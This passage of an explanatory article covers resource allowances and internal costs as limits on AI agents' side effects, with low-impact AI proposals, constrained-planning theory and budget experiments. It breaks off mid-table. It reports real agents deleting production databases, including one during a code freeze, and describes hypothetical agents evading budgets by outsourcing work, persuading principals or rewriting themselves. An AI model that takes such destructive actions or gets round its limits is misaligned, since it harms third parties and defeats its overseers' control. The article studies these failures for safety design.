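# Resource budgets and internal costs in AI agents as a way to limit harmful side effects

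## What side effects, allowances and internal costs are

An AI agent is a computer program that chooses and takes actions on its own to complete a task, such as running code, sending messages or buying tickets. Those actions can harm people and systems not mentioned in the task. Some proposals would limit this harm with budgets. Whoever assigns the task can cap what the agent may use up or change, or can make the agent subtract a cost from the value of every plan it considers. Employers similarly give staff spending limits, and governments tax pollution. In AI, these ideas come from two fairly separate lines of work, one on hypothetical agents that would disturb the world as little as possible, and the other on the running costs of agents built on large language models.

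Work on low-disturbance agents often starts from the fable of the Sorcerer's Apprentice. In Disney's version, in the film *Fantasia*, Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron with water and then cannot make it stop. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of AI alignment, retells the story with self-replicating broomsticks that repeatedly overfill the cauldron. The entry contrasts them with a "low-impact" agent, which would fill the cauldron while affecting everything else as little as possible.

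The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies how to keep advanced AI safe, turned the story into a small program in *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, the transcript of a talk at Google. The broom scores each outcome 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. It predicts the average score for each action it could take and picks one with a high average. Mickey would also give 1 for a full cauldron, but his scoring would have many more terms, such as subtracting 10 if the workshop flooded and a million if someone died. The broom's scoring leaves out flooding, so a full cauldron earns 1 whether the workshop is flooded or dry.

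This explains why the broom does nothing to avoid a flood. It causes one because it can never be quite certain that the cauldron is full. If it puts the chance at 99.9 per cent, since there might be a leak, another bucket would raise that chance a little. As long as the broom has strength to spare and water on the floor doesn't lower its score, adding another bucket is always the better choice, so even a goal that sounds modest gives it no reason to stop. A cartoon is not evidence about real machines. In MIRI's *AI Alignment*, an earlier talk on the same scene, the speaker concedes that arguing from fiction is a fallacy, though he still finds the outcome plausible for an agent with that score.

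In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagine a robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room and knocks over a vase of water in its path. They argue that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly gives no weight to the others, so the agent may cause major disruption for a tiny advantage in its task. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but it may not be feasible to add one for damage to the electrical sockets, the walls and everything else a robot could harm, so researchers have looked for limits that do not depend on a complete list.

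### The basic terms

In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) use *agent* for anything that can usefully be described as pursuing a goal, including people, companies and many AI systems. The *principal* is the person or organisation that gives the agent its task and sets its budget, as Mickey does in the fable. Principals deliberately leave many details open because, as Korinek and Balwit point out, an agent needs freedom of action to make use of its skill and knowledge. That same freedom causes trouble when the agent's goals are off. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI similarly expects agents to fill in details on their own while keeping their real-world side effects under control.

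A *plan* is a course of action the agent could take, such as "carry ten buckets, then stop". The *score* is the number the agent uses to rank its plans, and in the simplest models the agent carries out the highest-scoring plan. Agents built on language models do not usually compute such a number, so for them the score is an idealisation of whatever their training and instructions lead them to favour.

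A *side effect* is a change that the agent causes but its task did not call for, like the water on the workshop floor. Some side effects are harmful, meaning that they leave others worse off. Amodei and colleagues expect side effects to be bad on average, because they disturb things that people may have arranged to suit themselves. They offer this as a reason for caution, without measurements to support it.

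In economics, an *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on someone who had no part in the decision. *What Are Externalities?* (Helbling, 2010), an International Monetary Fund explainer, describes production, consumption and investment decisions that affect people outside the transaction. A typical example is factory smoke that drifts into a neighbour's house.

Side effects and externalities overlap, but neither contains the other. If an assistant told to "clean up my desktop" deletes all of its user's files, it causes a side effect but not an externality, because the harm falls on its principal rather than a third party. Korinek and Balwit count a surveillance system's intrusion on the people it watches as an externality, but because the intrusion is the task itself, it is not a side effect. Amodei and colleagues treat avoiding side effects as a proxy for avoiding harmful externalities,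 which is reasonable but misses cases like the surveillance system.

An *allowance* is a fixed upper limit on what the agent may use up or change while doing a task. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) give an agent a separate limit for each resource, for example 100,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that language models read and write), 50 calls to outside services, 10 rounds of work and $5 of external spending. Simple allowances are already common. Ye and Tan compared eight software frameworks for building agents and found that all of them let a developer limit both rounds and time. A principal can also agree an allowance with the agent in conversation. In an example from OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which describes how the company's models should behave, an assistant confirms before booking a business trip to London that it may spend up to $4,000 and must finish within 24 hours.

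An *internal price* is the amount that the agent subtracts from a plan's score for each unit of resource or side effect. It doesn't forbid any plan, but it makes the agent weigh a plan's benefits against its resource use and side effects. In a simple version from the earlier MIRI talk, the robot's score is 1 minus its impact if the cauldron is full and 0 minus its impact if the cauldron is empty. If a careful way of filling the cauldron has an impact of 0.3, it scores 0.7, which is better than the 0 the robot gets for standing still with an empty cauldron and no impact. A reckless way with an impact of 1.5 scores minus 0.5, which is worse than standing still. Working out numbers like 0.3 and 1.5 is hard, and researchers have proposed a range of side-effect measures, which are formulas for how much a plan changes the world, to do it.

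The *account* is the record of what the agent has used or changed, which the principal uses to apply the allowance or the price. In Ye and Tan's scheme, monitoring software keeps a running total for each resource, and the agent's contract ends as soon as any one total reaches its limit. Nobody knows exactly how many tokens a language model will use on a step until it has used them, so the total is updated late. Neither an allowance nor a price applies to a quantity that the account leaves out.

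### What the agent uses, what the principal pays and what others lose

In discussions of agent budgets, "cost" can mean the tokens, computing time or calls an agent uses, the money its principal pays, or the losses of people who never asked for the task to be done. These meanings are easy to confuse, but each quantity can rise or fall without the others.

Ye and Tan open with a case in which the principal's bill rose with the agents' consumption. In late 2025 an engineering team deployed a research system of four agents, two of which fell into a loop of asking each other for clarification. The loop ran for eleven days before anyone noticed, and the team received a bill for $47,000. The system had no stop conditions, budget limit or live cost monitoring. A token allowance would have ended the loop early. But because the team itself bore the loss, the case is good evidence that allowances protect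 principals from their agents and little evidence that they protect anyone else.

The IPCC, the United Nations' panel on climate science, uses a power station to show the difference between private and external costs. The owner pays for fuel, labour and transport, and considers these private costs when deciding how much to produce. Particles from the chimney harm the health of people nearby, but the owner usually gives this external cost little or no weight because there is no market in which to pay for it. The cost to society is the sum of the private and external costs.

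An agent's resource use also may not match what its principal pays. A principal with a flat-rate subscription may pay the same whether the agent runs for one hour or a hundred. An agent that deletes a shared folder uses almost no computing and may cost its principal nothing, even though colleagues lose weeks of work.

Official guidance for agents sometimes groups all of this under one name. OpenAI's examples of side effects include buying tickets, sending emails, deleting a user's files, and even generating tokens, because tokens consume the user's time and money. Grouping these together does no harm in an instruction to be careful, and in the same passage OpenAI also tells models to prefer methods that disrupt users and non-users as little as possible. But the grouping is a poor basis for a budget, because an agent can stay within a token limit and still delete files. The record OpenAI suggests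 for defining an agent's authority has fields for the permitted tools, the latest finishing time and the maximum cost, but none for losses to third parties. Those losses could be addressed only through restrictions on the tools or a free-text note.

Even the word "budget" is used in both senses. Ye and Tan use it for a limit on the resources an agent consumes. Amodei and colleagues, who suggest giving an agent a limited budget, mean a limit on its impact, measured in changes to the environment. The case for using resource limits to protect other people assumes that an agent with fewer resources will also do less damage.

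### Whose goals the agent serves

The difference between the principal's bill and other people's losses reflects a broader one between serving the principal and serving everyone the agent affects. Korinek and Balwit call an AI system directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, whether or not it imposes externalities on others. They call it socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society at large and take into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Their operator is the entity that creates, runs and controls the system, so it corresponds to the principal.

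They illustrate the difference with a man called Mark, who builds a recommendation system to keep people engaged on a social network. The system succeeds, but it also makes users more politically polarised. The example has two versions, which differ only in how Mark reacts. In the first, he learns of the polarisation and carries on regardless. The system has done what its operator wanted at the expense of society, which is a failure of social alignment. In the second, he is dismayed. The system has then failed its operator as well, because he gave it too narrow a goal and it produced a side effect he never wanted.

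The budget depends heavily on which Mark is in charge. The Mark who is dismayed by polarisation would count it against the system if somebody showed him how, so a better-designed account can help him. The other Mark has no reason to count it and, left to himself, will set whatever budget keeps his own costs down. Somebody else has to give him a motive, and Korinek and Balwit look for it in laws, social norms and markets.

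Social alignment, as Korinek and Balwit understand it, does not require an agent to have no effect on others. They think a system that creates a great deal of value but displaces some jobs may well be worth running, so long as society would choose that balance of good and bad effects. But the members of a society rarely all agree, and Kenneth Arrow showed around 1950 that no general method, short of letting one person dictate, turns many people's rankings into one consistent ranking. Korinek and Balwit therefore use a weaker test, under which an AI system violates social alignment if its choices contradict what people generally agree on, for instance that it is good to save lives. They add that "society" can be a small group, such as the people with a stake in one company, and that small groups usually find it easier to agree.

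### An invented example: the shared database

The following example, with all its figures, is invented. Several teams in a company share a database that has become slow. One team, the principal, tells an agent to speed it up. The agent finds five plans:

| Plan | Benefit to the principal (points) | Computing hours | Hours of work lost by other teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Rebuild the index at night | 6 | 4 | 0 |
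| Rebuild on a full copy | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| Delete another team's logs | 8 | 1 | 20 |
| Launch 500 parallel jobs | 10 | 500 | 60 |

An index is a lookup structure that lets a database find a record without reading through all the others. It can become disorganized over time, which slows searches, and rebuilding it restores the speed. Rebuilding it at night disrupts nobody. Working on a full copy of the database allows a more thorough job but briefly interrupts everyone when the copy replaces the original. Deleting logs, which are records of past activity, frees space immediately, but the team that owned them has to reconstruct what it needed. The 500 parallel jobs give the best result but prevent other teams from using the shared machines while they run.

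The benefit column gives the principal's own rating of the faster database. Computing hours are the resource the agent uses up, and the last column is the externality. The table omits what the principal pays because that depends on how the company charges for its machines. The 500 jobs would be expensive for the team if the company charged by the hour, but would cost it nothing extra under a fixed yearly fee.

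Suppose the team sets no budget of any kind and scores the agent only on the benefit column. The agent compares 0, 6, 9, 8 and 10, and launches the 500 parallel jobs.

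## The argument that limited resources limit harm

A cap on computing time looks like a simple way to stop the 500 jobs. With a limit of 100 hours the agent could not run them, and the other teams would keep the use of their machines. The reasoning behind such a cap is that an agent needs resources to do anything at all, harm included, so an agent with few resources cannot do much harm. For this to protect other people, six premises have to hold:

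1. *Serious harm to others takes many resources.* Cheap harm would defeat this premise. If one short command can ruin a stranger's month, a small allowance is little protection.
2. *The account includes all the resources a plan uses.* This fails if the agent can get work done where nobody counts it, for example on another team's machine.
3. *The agent cannot obtain more resources.* An agent that borrows, earns or steals extra computing makes its allowance meaningless.
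4. *The principal can set the limit near what the task needs.* A principal who does not know what the task needs may set the limit far too high or too low.
5. *An agent short of resources is no readier to risk harm.* This fails if scarcity makes a reckless shortcut more attractive than a careful method.
6. *Limits on single agents also limit the group.* A thousand agents could each keep well within their limits and still overload something they share.

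If all six hold, a small allowance protects bystanders without anyone having to list the vases, sockets and walls that the agent must not damage. Computing hours are also much easier to count than harm. These two advantages explain why people keep proposing the idea in different forms.

### Proposals for keeping an agent small

One proposal from online discussions of AI safety is to give every task a finite budget and a clear test of whether the agent has finished. It starts with the example of a woodcutter who has a dull axe and must decide how long to sharpen it before he begins. If he has ten trees to fell, he should stop sharpening when another minute would save only six seconds per tree, because he would then save only as much time as he spent. If the supply of trees were endless, even a tiny saving per tree would eventually add up to more than the time spent sharpening, so he would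 have no reason to stop.

A program that can improve other programs, including itself, faces the same choice. If its principal tells it to improve a chess program as much as it can, it may decide to improve itself first, and it is hard to predict how far it will go. The proposal therefore splits the job into three phases. In the first, the program may use 10,000 processor cycles (the basic steps of a computer chip) to write a plan, and must then wait for approval. The plan divides another 10,000,000 cycles between the other two phases, in which the program improves itself and then the chess program. A modern processor runs ten million cycles in a few thousandths of a second, so the figures are only illustrative.

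Dividing a fixed total between two activities is a small problem, which makes the agent's decision easier to check. A person or a less capable program has a fair chance of following the decision while the agent waits, and can also notice if the agent sends part of the work to another computer. The proposal does not suit every job. Its own counterexample is running the planet on humanity's behalf, which never finishes. It also does less for bystanders than for the principal, because a reviewer may understand a plan and still approve it without knowing whom it will hurt.

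*Summoning the Least Powerful Genie*, an essay that was online by September 2015, proposes penalising the agent for computing instead of capping how much it can compute. Its author doubts that anyone knows how much computing power a problem needs, or how much makes an AI dangerous, so a fixed cap would be a guess. In the essay's example, an AI plans how to collect 10,080 paperclips, and a separate program predicts each plan's chance of success. An AI that wanted the highest possible chance might make itself vastly more intelligent to reach 99.99 per cent. The essay proposes that the AI instead minimise the time it takes to find a plan with a 90 per cent chance. Such an AI has no reason to invent exotic technology or improve itself unless doing so saves time overall.

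One commenter asked why the plan an AI finds fastest should be the safest, since it might find unsafe plans more quickly than safe ones. The author answered that a less powerful intelligence could also have found a plan that needs little computing, and that the danger of superintelligence lies in its power. This is a fair answer to the fear of an AI taking over the world, but a poor one for harms that need no great intelligence, such as deleting the wrong files, which people of ordinary ability often do. The author also conceded that the AI would still search for loopholes in its task, though with less power.

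*Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* explains in more detail why a cost on thinking might make an agent less extreme. In a simple example, a slot machine prints tickets with random numbers between 0 and 1. The player pays a price *c* for each ticket and can cash in only the highest. If the best ticket so far shows *x*, buying one more raises the payout by (1 − *x*)²/2 on average. The player should stop when this gain is smaller than the price, which happens when *x* is above 1 − √(2*c*). At a price of 0.02, any ticket above 0.8 is good enough. At 0.08, anything above 0.6 will do, and at prices over 0.5, even the first ticket isn't worth buying.

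The agent behaves the same way if the tickets are plans and the price is a deduction from its score for evaluating each one. It stops at a plan that is good enough, even though it is still maximising its score after the deductions. The idea is exploratory, and the author expects that an agent could avoid the deductions by handing its thinking to another computer. Even if the agent doesn't do this, a shorter search only makes it less likely to choose a rare, extreme plan that is hard to find. The shorter search does nothing about harmful plans that are among the first the agent considers.

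A 2025 proposal for "bounded AI" limits what a system can do rather than how much computing it uses. The system should be good enough at some things to bring large benefits, but too weak at others to cause a catastrophe. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, already fits this description. Similarly, a system for drug research would not need to learn about politics or society, knowledge that might help it manipulate people. The developers would also state how far the system's effects can reach, inside and outside its field, and whether people could interrupt those effects in time.

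The proposal cited odd gaps in the abilities of the models of the day as somewhat encouraging. One model could answer doctoral-level science questions but could not play noughts and crosses perfectly. The proposal acknowledged uncertainty about how long such gaps would last, and a safety plan should not depend on them.

Their more lasting point is that in some domains, which they call high-risk, the abilities that bring large benefits are hard to separate from those that cause unacceptable damage. They think such domains are common, and give self-driving cars, medical research and software for life-critical systems as examples. The same difficulty applies to resource limits. Let *T* be the resources needed to do the task harmlessly, and *D* the smallest amount with which the agent could do serious harm. A limit *L* allows the task and rules out the harm only if *T* ≤ *L* < *D*. If *D* is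 smaller than *T*, no such limit exists, however much the principal knows.

### Why the goal itself has to need little

A critic of the finite-budget proposal objected that limiting resources is not enough if the goal remains open-ended. If a chess program can always get better, more computing is always useful, so the agent always has a reason to look for ways around its limit of ten million cycles. It might build a successor on another computer, persuade its principal to grant a larger budget or exploit a bug in the code. The limit holds only as long as such attempts fail. The critic would rather give the agent a goal that needs few resources, so that extra ones are of no use to it.

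A goal that needs only limited effort is harder to write than it sounds. Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* reserves the word "task" for a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible in a limited region, over a limited time and with limited effort. Telling the enchanted broom to fill the cauldron by one o'clock limits the region and the time but not the effort. There is only one cauldron, nothing after one o'clock counts, and the score cannot go above 1. But the broom still has some doubt about whether the cauldron is full, so it has a reason to keep adding buckets with as much effort as it can make.

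Arbital's solution is to let the broom accept any plan with an expected score of at least 0.95. Extra effort no longer makes a plan better, so the broom can carry out an adequate plan and stop. The broom no longer needs to flood the workshop, but it still could, because a plan that floods everything also fills the cauldron and passes the test. The broom's internal processes need limits too. For example, a part of the program that tries to save memory "as far as possible" would bring back the open-ended effort.

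In Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines asking an AI to paint every car on Earth pink and do nothing else. The AI should not seek more resources than the painting requires, and should ask before acquiring any new ones. He points out that an agent willing to accept any good-enough plan might accept a plan to rewrite itself as a maximiser, since the maximiser would also complete the task. In 2016 he listed designing an agent that reliably limits its effort as an open problem.

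Modest goals and resource limits support each other. Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* explains that an AI working on tasks of limited scope doesn't need to be as powerful as possible, so its designers can in principle limit its power to what those tasks require. The modest goal removes the agent's motive to escape the limit, and the limit restrains the agent if the goal is badly written. Neither rules out a plan that needs little effort and few resources, however harmful it is.

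### Does serious harm take many resources?

The shared database allows a test of the first premise on its own. Suppose the other premises hold, so that the account is complete, the agent cannot get more computing, and it is no more reckless when resources are short. The agent then chooses whichever plan within the limit most benefits the principal.

| Computing limit | Plan the agent chooses | Benefit to the principal (points) | Hours of work lost by other teams |
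|---|---|---|---|
| 500 hours or more | Launch 500 parallel jobs | 10 | 60 |
| 10 to under 500 hours | Rebuild on a full copy | 9 | 2 |
| 1 to under 10 hours | Delete another team's logs | 8 | 20 |
| Under 1 hour | Do nothing | 0 | 0 |

If the limit is lowered from 500 hours to 499, the principal loses one point and the other teams are saved 58 hours of work. A principal who had tried only that change would probably conclude that tighter limits are safer. But if the limit is lowered from 10 hours to 9, the agent can no longer make the full copy, so it deletes the logs instead, and the other teams' loss rises from 2 hours to 20. The principal again loses only one point, so it may not notice that anything has gone wrong.

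No computing limit makes the agent choose the night rebuild, which harms nobody. The rebuild takes four hours and earns 6 points, while deleting the logs takes one hour and earns 8. Any limit that allows the rebuild also allows the deletion, which the agent prefers. Knowing that a harmless method takes four hours would not help the principal, because the agent would still delete the logs if the limit were set at exactly four. In the notation above, *T* is 4 and *D* is 1, so the range of safe and useful limits is empty.

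Penalising the use of computing leads to the same result. Suppose the agent, much like the least powerful genie, looks for the plan that uses the least computing among those worth at least 6 points. It deletes the logs. The genie's penalty covers only the time it takes to find a plan, but *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* predicts that a practical penalty would also cover carrying the plan out, and would favour simple, fast plans. Such a penalty would also favour deletion, which is about as simple and fast as a plan can be.

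Tightening the limit can only remove plans from the agent's list, so the worst available plan never becomes more harmful. Under the worst plan available with 500 hours, the other teams lose 60 hours of work. With anything from 1 to under 500 hours, they lose at most 20. A computing limit therefore caps the most harm the agent can do, but the agent chooses among the remaining plans by the benefit to its principal, so a tighter limit can raise or lower the actual harm. How low the cap can go depends on what an agent can do with very few resources.

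Some harms grow with the resources an agent uses. Each job on a shared machine takes a little capacity from everyone else, so 500 jobs are much worse than five. An agent stuck in a loop may keep sending requests to someone else's website until the site slows down for all visitors. In cases like these, a cap on jobs or requests limits how much harm the agent can do, even if nobody foresaw the particular harm.

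Other harms require almost no resources from the agent. A command that deletes ten years of records can be as short as one that deletes an afternoon's notes. Disclosing a password or a medical diagnosis takes a few words. One mistaken email telling customers that a shop has closed could lose the shop a week's sales. The agent needs so little because other people have already done the work of compiling the records, keeping the information secret or earning the customers' trust. The damage in these cases depends mostly on what the agent can access, and very little on how many resources it uses.

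Agents in use have already caused harm that took few resources. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, an American company whose software car rental firms use to manage their bookings. The agent did this with a single call to PocketOS's cloud provider, Railway. The deletion took nine seconds, according to the company's founder, Jer Crane (Information Age, *Gone in 9 seconds*). Crane spent hours with customers reconstructing bookings from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails (Jacobs, 2026, *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*). As far as these accounts show, the rental firms had no part in the decision to use the agent, so their extra work was an externality.

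The data loss was temporary. On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data (Tom's Hardware, 2026). The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports a 30-hour outage, though in an AI-generated summary. The call that deleted the data would have used one of the 50 outside calls in Ye and Tan's sample allowance. In response, Railway changed its system so that such a call no longer deletes data immediately, which is a safeguard against any agent, whatever its budget.

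Fortune (2025) reported an earlier case, in July 2025, in which an agent made by the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze that should have prevented any changes. The database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. Jason Lemkin, the entrepreneur testing the agent, described the incident on social media. This case is weaker evidence of harm to outsiders because the report does not establish that the people and companies in the database lost anything.

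Both accounts come largely from the people whose data the agents deleted, and they made the news because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often agents do this. But the PocketOS case alone shows that an agent can seriously harm others without using many resources. The eleven-day loop in Ye and Tan's example used far more, and the team that had deployed the agents got the bill.

The premise is more plausible if something else already blocks the harms that take few resources. Suppose the company in the database example prevents agents from deleting other teams' logs. With a limit of 500 hours or more, the agent still runs the parallel jobs, and with a limit from 10 to under 500 hours, it still makes the full copy. With a limit from 4 to under 10 hours, it now chooses the night rebuild, and below 4 hours it does nothing. Tightening the limit no longer increases harm, and a principal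 who sets it near what the task needs gets a faster database without harming the other teams.

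## Planning under a fixed allowance

So far the database agent has chosen among five complete plans, knowing how much of its allowance each would use. Most agents plan one step at a time and often learn how much a step uses only by taking it, so they have to consider the allowance in every decision.

Suppose the company has blocked the deletion of logs and the agent has an allowance of 10 computing hours. It starts on the full copy, expecting to spend 4 hours copying, 5 rebuilding the index and 1 swapping the copy in, but the copying takes 6. An agent that looks only at the database would carry on, and the monitoring software would stop it four hours into the five-hour rebuild, wasting the work. An agent that also sees its remaining 4 hours can tell that it can no longer finish the full copy and switch to the night rebuild, which takes exactly 4.

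To plan this way, the agent needs its remaining budget as part of what it observes. After each action, the budget falls by what the action cost:

next budget = budget − cost of the action

The agent then rules out any action that could use more of the allowance than remains. It can also plan a fallback in case an action takes longer than hoped. If the copying is equally likely to take 4 hours or 6, an agent that starts the copy will finish half the time and earn 9 points, and will fall back on the night rebuild the other half and earn 6. Starting the copy is therefore worth 7.5 points on average, compared with 6 for going straight to the night rebuild.

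Checking one action at a time is not quite enough, because an action that fits within the allowance can leave the agent unable to finish with what remains. An agent that can always stop without using more of the resource never has to exceed its allowance, but stopping can still cause harm that the allowance does not cover. For example, if the agent has removed the old database index and has no computing hours left to build a new one, it can stop without using any more hours, but every other team is left with a slower database.

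### Constrained decision processes

The mathematical model for this kind of planning is the constrained decision process. It consists of the states the world can be in, the actions available in each state, and a budget. Each action has a reward, a cost, and a probability of leading to each next state. A *policy* is a rule that picks the agent's next action, and the agent looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward among those that stay within the budget. The cost can be any numerical quantity, so the same mathematics works for computing hours and for hours of work lost by other teams.

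The standard definition, which goes back to Eitan Altman and appears in *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023), applies the budget to the expected cost, which is the average over many runs. An average limit permits some very bad runs. For example, a plan that uses no machine time in 90% of runs and 100 hours in the other 10% averages 10 hours, so it meets an average limit of 10 hours. A strict limit of 10 hours, which must hold on every run, forbids it. The teams that share the machines would have good reason to prefer the strict limit, because a bad run leaves them without the machines for 100 hours.

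Lowering the average limit doesn't solve the problem. With a limit of 1 hour, the agent could still choose this plan one time in ten and do nothing otherwise, which would use 100 hours in one run out of a hundred. Only a limit of zero rules the plan out, because computing time is never negative and so can average zero only if it is always zero. But it also rules out every other plan that uses any computing.

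Some limits fall in between. *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties* (2023) describes one that caps the chance of going over budget and another that caps the average excess. The plan above has a 10 per cent chance of exceeding 10 hours, so it would fail a 5 per cent cap on that chance. When it does go over, it overruns by 90 hours, so its average excess is 9 hours.

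McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, study limits that must hold at every moment of every run. They give the example of a car, which stops when its fuel runs out even if it uses less than a full tank on average. They prove that a policy designed for an average limit can exceed a strict one by any amount. They also prove that an agent under a strict limit can do badly if it doesn't remember how much it has used. Suppose an agent has 10 hours and two jobs, each of which randomly takes either no time or 10 hours. If it remembers that the first job took no time, it can safely start the second. If it doesn't remember how long the first job took, it must give up one of the jobs or risk using 20 hours.

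Once the running cost is part of the state and the agent has ruled out actions that would exceed its allowance, ordinary planning methods can find the best policy, but they may take a long time. McMahan and Zhu show that the problem is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on every large case. It includes the knapsack problem of choosing the most valuable set of items for a bag with a weight limit, where the items are actions and the weights are their costs. Planning is easier when costs are measured in coarse units. If costs come in whole hours, an agent with a 10-hour allowance has only eleven possible balances to plan for, from 0 to 10.

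A running balance can make a limit hold on every run, as in *Saute RL* (2022), or on average, as in *Beyond Hard Constraints* (2026).

Stopping an agent after it overspends is a weaker protection than ruling out the overspending action beforehand. McMahan and Zhu criticise designs in which an overrun ends the run but the agent keeps the reward it has already earned. The agent then loses only the reward it might have earned afterwards, so near the end of its task it has little reason to avoid an overrun.

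### Agent Contracts

Agents built on language models rarely solve a constrained decision process. Their principals usually write the budget into the instructions, have software stop the agent when it runs out, or do both. Ye and Tan's Agent Contracts combine the two. A contract has seven parts:

- the input the agent receives
- the output it must deliver
- the skills it may use
- its limits on each resource
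- its time limit
- the criteria for success
- the conditions that end the contract

An active contract ends when the agent meets the success criteria, breaches a limit or runs out of time, or when somebody cancels it.

For outsiders, the list of skills may matter more than the resource limits. In Ye and Tan's example, an agent with a contract to analyse data is not allowed to use a payment service, even if it is technically able to. A contract for the database agent could likewise exclude deleting logs, which no useful computing limit could prevent.

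When one agent gives work to others, a *conservation rule* requires that their budgets add up to no more than its own. An agent with 100,000 tokens could give three helpers 40,000, 30,000 and 20,000 and keep 10,000 in reserve. A helper that recruits its own helpers must supply their tokens from its share, so the total never exceeds the original 100,000, however many layers there are. When a helper finishes, its unused tokens go back into a common pool.

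The software company Docker achieves the same goal more simply in its own agent product. According to *Budget*, a page of the product's manual, all agents assigned to the same named budget share one allowance. If each agent had its own, a run could multiply its spending just by starting more agents.

The conservation rule limits what agents receive, but an agent can still use more than it received. Because token counts arrive late, the monitoring software can refuse the next model call but can't interrupt one already in progress, so a single call can take the total past the limit. Docker checks its limits between turns for a similar reason, and its sample message shows a run that stopped after spending $0.0312 on a $0.0300 budget. According to Docker's manual, a model without a listed price also adds nothing to the recorded cost, so an agent could spend money that isn't counted.

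An overrun of about a tenth of a cent hardly matters. The delay would matter much more if the account recorded damage, because a single call can do a lot of harm, as the PocketOS deletion showed.

#### What the experiments found

Ye and Tan tested their contracts in four experiments. In the largest, one agent wrote code for 70 programming problems and another tested it and asked for revisions. With a contract, the pair had 50,000 tokens and at most three rounds per problem, and they saw how much of each they had used. Without one, they had up to six rounds and no token limit. The contracts cut average token use by 90 per cent, from 34,606 to 3,461. The pair solved 52.9 per cent of the problems with contracts and 60.0 per cent without.

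That gap is five problems out of 70. Its p-value is 0.13, so a gap at least this large would occur by chance about one time in eight if contracts made no difference. This evidence is too weak to establish that contracts cause a loss, but it doesn't rule one out.

The token limit itself probably had no effect here. Ye and Tan report so little variation between the 70 runs under contract that none can have used much more than 30,000 tokens, well below the limit of 50,000. The savings must have come from the lower number of rounds, the budget information in the agents' instructions, or both.

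In the second experiment, three agents researched, analysed and reported on 50 topics. The budgets handed out never broke the conservation rule, but agents could still exceed them. One agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the software halted it. Report quality varied far less under contract, though much of that difference came from one very bad run without a contract.

The two smaller experiments also compared resource use with results. In 24 crisis-message writing exercises, agents under contract used 23 per cent fewer tokens, with no significant difference in quality. One agent without a contract kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything. On 50 logic puzzles, a model solved 70 per cent with 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, and 86 per cent with 90 seconds and moderate reasoning.

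All four experiments measured spending and how well the agents did their tasks. None measured harm to others.

### Telling an agent its budget and stopping it

Ye and Tan's agents knew their budgets and also worked under enforced limits, so the code test can't separate the two effects. *Does Your Agent Need to Know Its Budget?* (Nabi, Ul Alam and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment designed to separate them. In the main test, an agent tried to repair 136 faulty programs, four times each under five conditions, with a budget of 1,532 tokens per attempt. In some conditions, the software enforced the budget by refusing any model call that looked likely to exceed it. In the others, the only limit was a hidden ceiling of 40,000 tokens. As a placebo, the agent in one condition read a sentence unrelated to budgets that was about as long as the budget notice.

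| What the agent was told | Budget enforced? | Programs repaired | Average tokens per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No | 73.5% | 10,088 |
| Its budget | No | 76.5% | 9,281 |
| Nothing | Yes | 53.5% | 630 |
| An unrelated sentence | Yes | 60.7% | 602 |
| Its budget | Yes | 57.9% | 609 |

Enforcing the budget without telling the agents about it lowered the repair rate by 20 percentage points and cut the tokens used per successful repair from 13,720 to 1,179. Agents that were told the budget but not held to it used about six times the stated amount.

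Telling the agent about an enforced budget did no more to raise the repair rate than a placebo, an unrelated sentence. The rate was 57.9 per cent with the announcement and 53.5 per cent with neither, but compared with the placebo, the announcement changed it by −2.8 points (95 per cent confidence interval −6.2 to +0.7). Nabi and colleagues also tried other wordings and a countdown after each turn, and none came close to the 10-point improvement they had chosen in advance as the smallest effect of interest. The programs were short and the models small, so larger agents on longer tasks might make better use of the information.

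Agents may also be poor at judging how much they need. *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, and all five underestimated the resources they still needed more often than they overestimated them.

Stopping an agent when it exceeds its budget can deprive the principal of work the agent would have finished, but some failures have other causes. In *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), agents tried to turn their abilities into cheap programs that could do a task at scale, on a budget of 5 million tokens. The software stopped 21 runs for exceeding the budget. When the experimenters repeated those runs without the stop, some agents did much better. Even so, most of the 60 runs in the experiment fell short of what the underlying language model achieved when it did the task directly.

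### Steering and training agents to keep to a budget

Telling agents about costs helped more when they had a choice of what to buy. In *Budget-Constrained Agentic Large Language Models*, Liu, Tian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 765 tasks that required paid tools, such as data services. Each task had a budget of 50 and about 20 tools, with invented prices between 5 and 50 per use. Without cost information, the model GPT-4.1 mini overspent on 65.5 per cent of tasks. When it could see the prices and its running total, it overspent on 32.8 per cent and chose cheaper tools on average. That rate is still far too high for a principal who needs agents to stay within budget.

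Their remedy, called INTENT, checks each purchase before the agent makes it. A second model simulates the rest of the agent's plan, assuming that every tool works as intended. Tools often fail and agents try again, so INTENT divides each price by the tool's estimated chance of success. A tool that costs 10 and works half the time counts as 20, because the agent will need two attempts on average. An agent with 30 left might plan to use that tool and then one that costs 15 and works three times in four. The listed prices total 25, but the adjusted total is 40, so at its neutral setting INTENT would block the first purchase, show the agent the likely overrun and have it plan again.

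| Model and method | Tasks over budget | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini, told its budget | 32.8% | 30.9% |
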